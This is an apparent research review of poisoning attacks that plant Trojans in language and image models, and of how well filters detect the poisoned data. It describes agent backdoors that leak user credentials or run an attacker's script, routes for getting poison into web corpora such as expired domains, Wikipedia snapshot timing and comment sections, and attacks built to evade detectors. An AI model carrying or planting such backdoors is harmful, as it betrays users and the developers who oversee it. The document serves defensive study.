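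Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different Trojan, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They resumed the model's training from halfway through and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them. When they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the Trojan, possibly because it has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data.

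Fine-tuning gave similar results. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the success rate. According to this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from about 30 to about 34. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

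A theoretical result helps to explain why a tiny poison fraction can be enough. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger has to be at each poison fraction for a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can't learn new features, a poison fraction 100 times smaller requires a trigger ten times stronger. If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the trigger only has to be about three times stronger for the same reduction. Even then, a fixed number of poisoned examples needs a stronger trigger as clean data is added.

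### How far the result extends

It is easy to plant a Trojan that makes a model produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant Trojans that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails. It also notes that nobody knows whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining Trojans would survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned models that had the language-switching Trojan to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the Trojan in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

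Other evidence on whether Trojans survive later training is mixed. Reese and colleagues describe earlier experiments that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four kinds of attack had a measurable effect after later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others, deactivated a Trojan planted during fine-tuning.

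Two studies from 2026 tested Trojans in agents, which are models that can run commands. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. As Souly and colleagues had found, the Trojan's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But it never reached 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and did so regularly only from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a much weaker test of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant.

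Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous Trojan, which makes an agent run a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean training. Many of the poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change that mentioned the command as a routine step. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned and the trigger was file paths containing "anthropic", the four-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts.

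A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger. In a single training run at each poison fraction, the success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The lowest fraction corresponds to 2,500 documents, so 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents of the same length. Because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their fraction of the training data, but it does show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack.

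An attack's success also depends on which examples the attacker poisons. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on that choice, with the number of poisoned examples held fixed. So 250 is best understood as the count for one simple Trojan. The false alarm problem depends on whether the required count grows with the amount of clean data, and the best evidence so far, up to 260 billion tokens, suggests that it barely does.

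### How poisoned documents enter a corpus

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. The first works on image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which an attacker can buy in order to replace the images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

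The second exploits datasets that copy a website at predictable times. Editors usually reverse vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but the official snapshot process reads the articles in a known order. An attacker can therefore estimate when the snapshot will reach a page and edit it just before.

Carlini and colleagues proposed defences that don't involve searching for poison. A dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, which is a short code that changes if the content changes. Wikipedia can randomise the order of its snapshots or delay including new edits. But a hash doesn't help if the item already contained poison when the maintainer first collected it.

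Public comment sections let an attacker plant poisoned text on many websites at once. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted simulated comments into saved web pages to estimate how many would reach a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the usual filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

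However, those 250 pages might not be enough to plant the Trojan. The comments averaged 37.5 words on pages of otherwise ordinary text, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. Graf and colleagues also found that when a developer rewrites web text with a language model, the process removes this kind of gibberish but preserves about two-thirds of false claims.

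### Calculating precision

Suppose a corpus contains K poisoned documents and N clean ones, and a test has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. It flags tK poisoned documents and fN clean ones, so

precision = tK / (tK + fN).

If the fraction of poisoned documents stays the same as the corpus grows, precision doesn't change. With 0.1% of documents poisoned, a test that catches 99% of the poison and flags 1% of clean documents has a precision of about 9% at any corpus size. If the number of poisoned documents stays constant instead, precision falls almost in inverse proportion to corpus size.

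The table applies the same test to a corpus with 250 poisoned documents, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. The first two rows use the smallest and largest dataset sizes in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The third uses the size of TxT360-CC, where it is only an assumption that 250 documents would still be enough.

| Clean documents | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision | False positive rate for 50% precision |
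|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 247.5 | 60,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 24,000 |
| 260 million | 247.5 | 2.6 million | 0.01% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 6.4 billion | 247.5 | 64 million | 0.0004% | 1 in 26 million |

Catching the last 1% of poisoned documents would barely change these precisions, because it would add only two or three documents to the flagged set. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten would make precision about ten times higher.

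How much poison a stricter threshold would miss depends on how well the test separates poisoned documents from clean ones. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of the same width. To catch 99% of the poison while flagging 1% of clean documents, the two averages must be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. To flag only one clean document in a million while still catching 99% of the poison, they must be about 7.1 apart. That is a modest increase for so many fewer false alarms, but real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve, as RONI's seemed to. In the earlier illustration of noise, by comparison, removing one example changed accuracy by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

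A false positive rate this low is also hard to confirm. Even if a test raised no false alarms on three million documents, the defender could be only 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. Those documents would have to be free of poison and representative of the whole corpus, and trusted sets are rarely that large.

### Reviewing or deleting flagged documents

Low precision is a serious problem if people have to check what the test flags. In the corpus of 260 million documents, a reviewer would read about 10,500 flagged documents for each poisoned one. At a minute per document, one person would need about 22 years of full-time work to read every flagged document. Even for the 6-million-document corpus, the review would take half a year. The reviewer might also miss poisoned documents, since some of Hu and colleagues' read like ordinary technical notes.

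Some systems can tolerate a higher false positive rate. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) studies poisoned documents in databases that language models search for answers. It describes manual review as practical at one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals because this produces fewer than ten alerts a day. A single scan of 260 million documents at the same rate would produce 26,000 alerts.

But the developer of a language model could automatically delete every flagged document instead of reviewing them. This would remove 1% of the clean data, regardless of the size of the corpus or how few of the flagged documents are poisoned. A test with a precision of 0.01% could therefore still be usable.

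Developers already discard far more than 1% of their data. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, ordinary filters removed about 94% of the pages with inserted comments that had survived text extraction. Losing a further 1% would probably make little difference to the model if it were a random sample. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against reviewing flagged documents but a weak one against deleting them.

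Deletion has some disadvantages. The developer still doesn't know whether an attack took place, because the test flags millions of documents either way, and anyone who wants to trace the attacker still needs high precision. The developer also loses data even when none of it is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-caption data that removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture of sources.

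### Which documents are lost

The documents a test wrongly flags are unlikely to be a random sample. Many tests look for something unusual, and a clean document can be unusual because it is in a rare language, uses technical vocabulary or describes an uncommon experience. In *Semantic Chameleon*, a detector that looked for suspicious keywords performed very differently on general text and on a computer-security forum, where words associated with attacks are normal. Barreno and colleagues similarly worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new type of spam.

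An average false positive rate can hide heavy losses in one kind of text. Suppose that 260,000 of the 260 million documents are in one rare language, and that the test wrongly flags 20% of them. The overall false positive rate could still be 1%, because these 52,000 documents would be only 2% of the 2.6 million flagged. But removing them would take away a fifth of the model's training documents in that language.

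Wrongly deleting a document does more harm when nothing else in the corpus contains the same information. *CleanBase* (2026), which removes malicious documents from searchable databases, found that deleting some clean documents had a negligible effect when others contained the same information. Losing the only detailed description of a rare disease would matter more than losing one of fifty copies of a news story. A test that flags documents with an unusually large effect on the model could be especially harmful, since having no close equivalent may itself give a document a large effect.

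Carlini and colleagues cite a warning by Birhane and colleagues that careless filtering is likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". The warning was about harmful content in image datasets, but it applies equally to poison filters.

A developer could set a separate threshold for each language or source so that none loses more than 1% of its documents. This would protect rare text, but an attacker could then hide poison in a category where clean documents often get high scores. The developer could also read a random sample of 1,000 of the 2.6 million flagged documents. The sample would probably contain no poison, but it would show what kinds of clean text the test removes.

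### How much poison the test has to catch

With automatic deletion, the main question is whether the poisoned documents that remain can still plant the Trojan. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents. If we treat 100 as a safe number to leave behind, the test needs a true positive rate of at least

t = 1 − 100 / K.

If the attacker adds 250 poisoned documents, catching 60% of them would be enough, and the required rate rises as the attacker adds more. The last column of the table shows how many pages the attacker would have to try to comment on, based on Graf and colleagues' estimate that 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus.

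| Poisoned documents in the corpus | True positive rate needed | Pages the attacker must try |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 190,000 |
| 500 | 80% | 380,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 770,000 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 7.7 million |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 77 million |

A filter can therefore be useful even if it misses a lot of poison, because it forces the attacker to plant more. If it catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker must plant ten times as many to leave the same number in the corpus. This is a real obstacle for someone posting comments, but less of one for someone who can buy expired domains. If the limit of 100 also applied to images, a filter would have to catch 99.75% of the 40,000 that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60.

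Hu and colleagues argue that filters need "near-perfect recall", meaning a true positive rate close to 100%. Their results with the rare-string trigger suggest that a less accurate filter would still help, since reducing the poison fraction from 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. But some attacks still worked at the lowest fraction they tested, and one success could let an attacker run any program on the user's machine.

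The formula also assumes that the test catches or misses each poisoned document independently. If an attacker writes them all in the same style, the test may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly available filtering tools on their own text before posting it. An attacker who can also run the poison test can keep rewriting the documents until they pass, and the true positive rate that the defender measured on older attacks would then be a poor estimate of the rate for this one.

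## Scoring every example with one trained model

A filter for a very large corpus has to be accurate and use little compute. With the filters that use the least, the defender trains one model on the whole dataset, or takes an existing one, and uses it to compute a suspicion score for every example in one pass. The score depends on how the model represents the example or how easily the model learned it, and doesn't estimate the example's effect on the model.

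A representation is the list of numbers that one of the model's inner layers produces for an input. Computing it takes less compute than computing a gradient. Most influence estimates, PS and target-aware RONI require the defender to know the trigger or to have seen the Trojan at work. Methods that use representations don't, but the defender has to assume that the model represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones.

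### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argued that a Trojan leaves a trace in a network's representations. A network that classifies stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs has to respond strongly to the square. Its representations of the poisoned images should therefore differ from those of real speed-limit signs in a consistent direction. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

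1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their representations.
3. Average these representations and subtract the average from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector, v, of the matrix that has one centred representation in each row.
5. Score each example x by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
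6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train again on what remains.

If R(x) is the representation of x and R̄ is the average for its label, then

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

As an illustration, suppose that clean representations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A share ε of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned examples lie a distance d away from the clean ones in one direction. The variance in that direction is then

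1 + ε(1 − ε)d².

With 5% of the class poisoned and d = 4, the variance is 1.76 in the direction of the poison and 1 in every other direction, so v points towards the poison. The average score is about 15 for poisoned examples and 1 for clean ones.

The same calculation shows why the method works poorly when poison is rare. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million and the same distance, the variance rises by about 0.000015. The poisoned documents would have to lie about 1,000 standard deviations away to double the variance. In a real corpus, the direction of greatest variation would almost certainly reflect something ordinary, such as a document's language or topic. A defender can score examples along several leading directions, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) did, but a signal this weak might not appear in any of them.

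Tran and colleagues found that their method removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon reported that the method usually failed on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers flagged the 135 most extreme images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most of the class pairs they tried, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though they assumed that the defender knew which class to search.

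In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on Trojan defences and reran some of the methods. They found that spectral signatures often preserved a model's accuracy on clean inputs but left the Trojan active.

### Clusters and easy examples

Activation clustering, also from 2018, splits the representations of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. It relies on the poisoned examples forming their own group. But clean examples can also form two groups, such as indoor and outdoor photographs of dogs, and a few hundred poisoned examples among millions are unlikely to determine how the class splits.

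*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested activation clustering on four clean-label Trojans, each planted by poisoning 1% of 50,000 images. After the data was filtered and the model retrained, one Trojan succeeded 4% of the time. The other three still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

Loss-based isolation scores examples by how quickly the network learns them instead of by their representations. In Anti-Backdoor Learning, a 2021 method, the defender records each example's loss during training and flags the examples with the lowest losses. Poisoned examples should be among them because a trigger is an easy shortcut, which the network learns early. The handwritten zeros in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment followed this pattern.

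A low loss is a less reliable sign of poisoning when the loss also depends on chance. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested loss-based isolation on models that learn to match images with captions in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. These models compare each image with the other captions in its batch, so an image's loss depends partly on which captions happen to be there. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. With one of their two image networks, loss-based isolation scored between 28% and 64% across ten attacks.

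### Outliers among image–caption pairs

Huang and colleagues had much better results with a general method for finding outliers. They used the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download from CC3M, a dataset collected from the web. In their main attack, the trigger was a small black-and-white patch, and the poisoned images had captions describing a banana. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, was enough for the Trojan to succeed every time.

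To score an image, they drew a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measured the distance from the image's representation to its 16th-nearest neighbour in the batch. They then compared this distance with the same measurement for each of the 16 neighbours:

score(q) = average over the neighbours o of [distance₁₆(q) / distance₁₆(o)].

A score near 1 means the image is in about as crowded a region as its neighbours. If an image's 16th-nearest neighbour is 0.9 away and the corresponding distance for every neighbour is 0.3, the score is 3.

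The poisoned images lie close to one another and far from everything else, so each would have many near neighbours in the full dataset. But when 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image's neighbours in the batch are therefore usually all clean and distant. This score therefore works better when poisoned images are rare, whereas rarity weakens a spectral signature.

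The score can fail when poison is common. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, a batch contained about 200 poisoned images, which became one another's neighbours, and the AUC fell to 63%. Using 256 neighbours instead of 16 raised it to nearly 100%.

The table shows how well the score separated poisoned images from clean ones in CC3M. The last column gives the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned images. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

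| Attack | Image network | Poison fraction | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.25% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Three triggers with different targets | ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 98.7% | 4.4% |
| Patch | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 71.5% | 79.1% |

In the first row, the defender would catch about 218 of the 230 poisoned images and also flag about 5,700 clean ones. Precision would be just under 4%, but deleting every flagged image would remove only a quarter of a percent of the data. The clean-label attacks, in which the captions already described a banana, were harder to detect, and the scores from ViT-B/16 were less reliable in most cases.

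Huang and colleagues also tested whether filtering stops the Trojans from working. Using a close variant of the score with ResNet-50, they removed the most suspicious 10% of the pairs and trained again. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. The clean-label Trojan also stopped working, although the filter must have missed at least about 80 of its roughly 1,600 poisoned images. Two other attacks still worked some of the time, with success rates of 9.6% and 15.0%.

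Many of the clean images with high scores were not worth keeping. Some were placeholders with a message that the original image was no longer available, paired with the missing image's caption. This helps explain why deleting a tenth of the data did so little harm.

The search also found what may be a natural Trojan. Similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles appeared 798 times with the same caption. Huang and colleagues constructed a trigger from one of these pictures, using a publicly released model trained on a larger web collection. Adding the trigger to other images made the model match them with the cake caption 98.9% of the time. For comparison, triggers constructed for an arbitrary target worked at most 45% of the time, though they were built from random patterns instead of a relevant picture.

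### The cost of detection and the cost of the model

Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. Loss-based isolation took 4.1 hours on the same hardware. The 15 minutes exclude the roughly 100 GPU-hours spent training the model that produces the representations.

Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment on CC12M, a larger collection of the same kind. Training took 400 GPU-hours for each attack, and detection took 64. The detection figure probably includes several slower methods that they ran for comparison, as the CC3M figure does. Even so, training took more than six times as long as detection.

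Each image only has to be compared with a batch of fixed size, so the GPU time needed for scoring grows in proportion to the dataset. At the CC3M rate, scoring 6.4 billion pairs would take about 2,800 GPU-hours, and training the model in the same way would take about 280,000. The earlier estimate for computing gradients was 660,000 GPU-hours, but it was for a far larger model, which accounts for much of the difference.

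The defender may be able to score the data with a smaller model than the one that will be deployed. Huang and colleagues suggest detecting poison with ResNet-50 and then training any other network on the cleaned data. The larger model would then need only one training run. This works only if the smaller model learns enough about the trigger for the poisoned examples to stand out.

### Detectors that use trusted examples

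A method called SCR, from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, achieves high detection rates on image classifiers with the help of 30 trusted images per class. It starts with a classifier trained on the suspect data and then works as follows:

1. For each training image, find the weighted mixture of trusted images from the same class whose representation is closest to the image's own.
2. Subtract the mixture's representation from the image's. The remainder, or residual, is whatever the trusted images can't account for.
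3. In each class, look for a direction in which many residuals have shifted together.
4. Select the classes where this shared shift is unusually large compared with the other classes.
5. In those classes, flag the images whose residuals extend unusually far in that direction, using the trusted images to set the threshold.

A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because unusual clean images also have large residuals. When Yang and colleagues flagged images by the size of the residual instead of its direction, the average true positive rate on one dataset fell from 99.9% to 16.0%.

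They compared SCR with eight other detectors, using twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of two datasets with more classes. The other detector in each row is the one of those eight with the highest average true positive rate.

| Dataset | Training images | SCR: true positives | SCR: false positives | Best rival: true positives | Best rival: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 86.0% (SPECTRE) | 3.1% |
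| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 68.8% (SAM-Beatrix) | 5.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 87.0% (Confusion Training) | 1.2% |

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, extra help by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned images. Every rival to SCR missed more than a fifth of the poison in at least one attack on each dataset. Confusion Training, for example, caught nearly all of the poison in most attacks on Tiny ImageNet but none in one clean-label attack. SCR also flagged nothing in the three datasets when they contained no poison.

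These low false positive rates depend heavily on step 4. Without it, SCR searched every class for a shared shift, found accidental ones in clean classes, and flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. But step 4 assumes the attack has a single target class, which stands out from the others. A corpus of web text has no classes, so a defender would first have to find another way to divide it.

The defender must also obtain the trusted images, which number 300 for CIFAR-10 but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. SAGE, the method Han and colleagues propose, needs far fewer, but some of them must be poisoned. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has 20 images confirmed clean and two confirmed poisoned. SAGE scores every other image by whether its representation is more similar to the clean examples or the poisoned ones. The representations come from a network trained on a separate dataset, so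 the poison can't affect them.

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on attacks without triggers, in which 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean, a false positive rate of about 1% or less. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Training the network took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and scoring 50,000 images took four minutes.

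SAGE was less effective against the four clean-label Trojans. They succeeded about 90% of the time or more without a defence, and still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time after SAGE filtered the data. All four succeeded less often after filtering with FLARE, a rival defence, but models trained on the data FLARE left were only 46% to 55% accurate on clean images.

### How rare the poison was in these tests

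The table below shows precision, calculated from the reported error rates, for the tests with the smallest poison fractions. The SAGE figures are for the attacks without triggers.

| Test | Poisoned examples | Dataset size | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 50,000 | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% | 49–65% |
| SAGE, Tiny ImageNet | 250 | 100,000 | 50% | 0.06% | 67% |
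| SCR, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 100% | 0.56% | 26% |
| SCR, CIFAR-100 | 50 | 50,000 | 100% | 0.11% | 48% |
| Local outlier score, CC3M | 230 | 2.3 million | 95% | 0.25% | 4% |

Only the CC3M test had a few hundred poisoned examples among millions. If 250 documents were enough to poison a corpus of 260 million, poisoned documents would be about 100 times rarer than poisoned examples were in that test, and 1,000 times rarer than in any test of SCR.

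Most published tests are even further from these conditions. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% had been tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images. The most common poison fractions were 1% and 5%, and papers rarely reported how long a defence took to run.

Abad and colleagues tested several defences on ImageNet-1K, and only Meta-Sift stopped the Trojans while keeping the model accurate. Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset of the data, which can be easier than finding all the poison. Han and colleagues instead used it to remove the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images it rated least clean, which caught at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images.

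### Poison in the trusted set

Detectors that use a trusted set can fail badly if it contains any poison, because they may then treat similar poisoned examples as normal. The 2023 Meta-Sift paper, as reported by Han and colleagues, tested five such defences and found that their performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. For one detector, a single poisoned image in a trusted set of 100 made the results worse than random selection.

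Checking the trusted examples by hand doesn't reliably prevent this. In the same paper, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content but correct labels. SAGE also depends on having clean examples, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when some of them are poisoned.

The risk depends on where the trusted examples come from. If a defender draws M examples at random from data with a poison fraction p, the chance of including at least one poisoned example is

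1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

A clean trusted set is easier to assemble at random from a very large corpus. In several of the clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, 10% of the target class was poisoned, so 30 random images from that class would include at least one poisoned image 96% of the time. If 250 documents in a corpus of 260 million were poisoned, 6,000 random documents would include at least one of them only about 0.6% of the time. A developer who relies on a reputable source, such as Wikipedia, instead of random sampling gives attackers a reason to target that source.

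SAGE has the opposite problem, because its defender has to find some poisoned examples first. In that corpus, someone would have to read about two million documents, on average, to find two poisoned ones.

### When poisoned examples look normal

Tran and colleagues regarded spectral signatures as a barrier that any undetectable attack would have to overcome. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that an attacker can overcome it. They first confirmed that a wide range of existing attacks produced separate representations for clean and poisoned examples. They then designed attacks that weaken the link between the trigger and the target label during training, which reduces the separation while keeping the Trojan effective. Defences that rely on separation performed poorly against these attacks.

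Yang and colleagues tested detectors against one of these attacks on Tiny ImageNet, with 0.3% of the images poisoned. Six of the eight rival detectors either caught less than 60% of the poisoned images or failed to identify the poisoned class. A seventh caught 98% but flagged a third of the clean images. Confusion Training caught 85% with a false positive rate of 3.9%, and SCR caught 99% with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

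So the attack hid the poison from some measurements of the representations but not all. SCR could still detect the poison because the trusted images accounted for much of the ordinary variation that had hidden it. But Qi and colleagues designed their attack before SCR existed, and an attacker who knows about a new detector can design an attack to evade it.

Huang and colleagues tested their outlier score against an attacker who added a penalty for high scores to the training objective. Detection became slightly easier, which they attribute to each image having different neighbours in every random batch. This attacker controlled training, which someone who only supplies data can't do. The test doesn't show how the score would perform against poisoned images designed to resemble clean ones.

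### Language models as filters

A defender with text data can also ask a language model to judge whether each example is suspicious. This needs no model trained on the suspect data, and the judge can consider the text's meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on poisoned instruction data that gives a model a favourable attitude towards a chosen person, religion or country.

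The main experiments covered six treatments of the data. One was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Two flagged examples by unusual word frequencies. Two used a language model as a judge. One judge had no information about the attack, while the other had a full description of it, including the target, the method and examples of the kind of text to look for. The sixth treatment used a language model to paraphrase every response.

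The judges could catch other kinds of poison. In a dataset poisoned with a conspicuous trigger word, the judge without information flagged every poisoned example and 6% of the clean ones. In a separate test, a judge with a description of the attack removed all 1,035 examples that contained a hidden code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

Against Phantom Transfer, the uninformed judge flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. The fully informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8%, and neither word-frequency filter flagged more than 5.4%. These rates are no higher than we would expect from false alarms, since the uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

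Draganov and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the treated data and asked it 50 variants of a question about its favourite person, religion or country. The table shows how often the model named the attacker's target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Fully informed judge | Every response paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
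| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing usually helped more than filtering but rarely removed the effect. A judge can only reject what it can recognise in a single example, and here the individual examples looked harmless. The attack also worked with a trigger, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped that version.

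Draganov and colleagues tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 Mini, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, and the attack survived these too in nearly every case. But this was not a fair test of one-pass scores, because every example in these datasets was poisoned, and methods that look for a minority of unusual examples had no clean majority to compare them with. The judges' failure is more informative, because a judge with a full description of the attack doesn't need clean examples.

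The attack also requires much more control over the data than the ones Souly and colleagues studied. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, and even the version with a trigger used a half-poisoned dataset. It is therefore a greater danger to a developer who gets a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier than to one who collects billions of documents from the web.

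## Testing groups or a shortlist instead of every example

One-pass scores take little compute because they don't measure how an example changes the model. A defender can measure that with a test that takes more compute, such as retraining, and run it fewer times by testing many examples together or by using a one-pass score to choose a shortlist to test.

### Retraining without one source at a time

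Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, grouped training examples by source. They considered a network of devices, such as sensors, that send data to a central model. An attacker who takes over a few devices controls all the data from those devices and none from the others, so the examples from one device tend to be either mostly poisoned or mostly clean. The same reasoning can apply to social media or credit card accounts. The defender needs a record of each example's source that the attacker can't forge.

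The method works as follows:

1. Divide the untrusted data by source.
2. Train one model on all of it and another on everything except one source.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on a trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, remove that source for good.
5. Repeat for every other source.

Testing each device's examples together is the kind of group method that Liu and colleagues contrasted with RONI and PS. If 100 devices contribute 50 examples each, the defender makes 100 comparisons instead of 5,000. The effect is also easier to measure, because removing 50 poisoned examples usually changes a model more than removing one.

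Grouping saves less compute than you would expect from these counts when the alternative is RONI as originally published. Each comparison between sources requires training on nearly the whole dataset, while RONI trains on small samples. In Baracaldo and colleagues' experiments, RONI drew 20 training examples ten times for each candidate, so it trained on about 410 examples per candidate. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, retraining without each source takes less compute than RONI only when there are fewer than about 400 sources. Grouping takes less compute than retraining the full model for every example whenever the sources contribute more than one example each.

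### Grouping compared with RONI

Baracaldo and colleagues compared their method with the calibrated version of RONI. In the main experiments, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on synthetic data with two features per example. The attack flipped the labels of some examples and shifted their features. Compromised devices sent only poisoned examples, and honest devices sent only clean ones. The table shows some of the results, measured as accuracy on separate clean test data, where guessing would give 50%.

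| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Grouping by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 20% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |

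With 10 examples per device and 20% of devices compromised, the model was 75.4% accurate after grouping but barely better than guessing after RONI filtering. Grouping did better than RONI in every setting with 20% to 60% of devices compromised.

Group testing did worse when only 10% of devices were compromised and each one contributed 50 or 70 examples. With 50 examples per device, the model was less accurate after grouping than with no defence. A false alarm in a group test discards all of an honest device's data, and Baracaldo and colleagues warn that these mistakes can be very harmful when groups are large.

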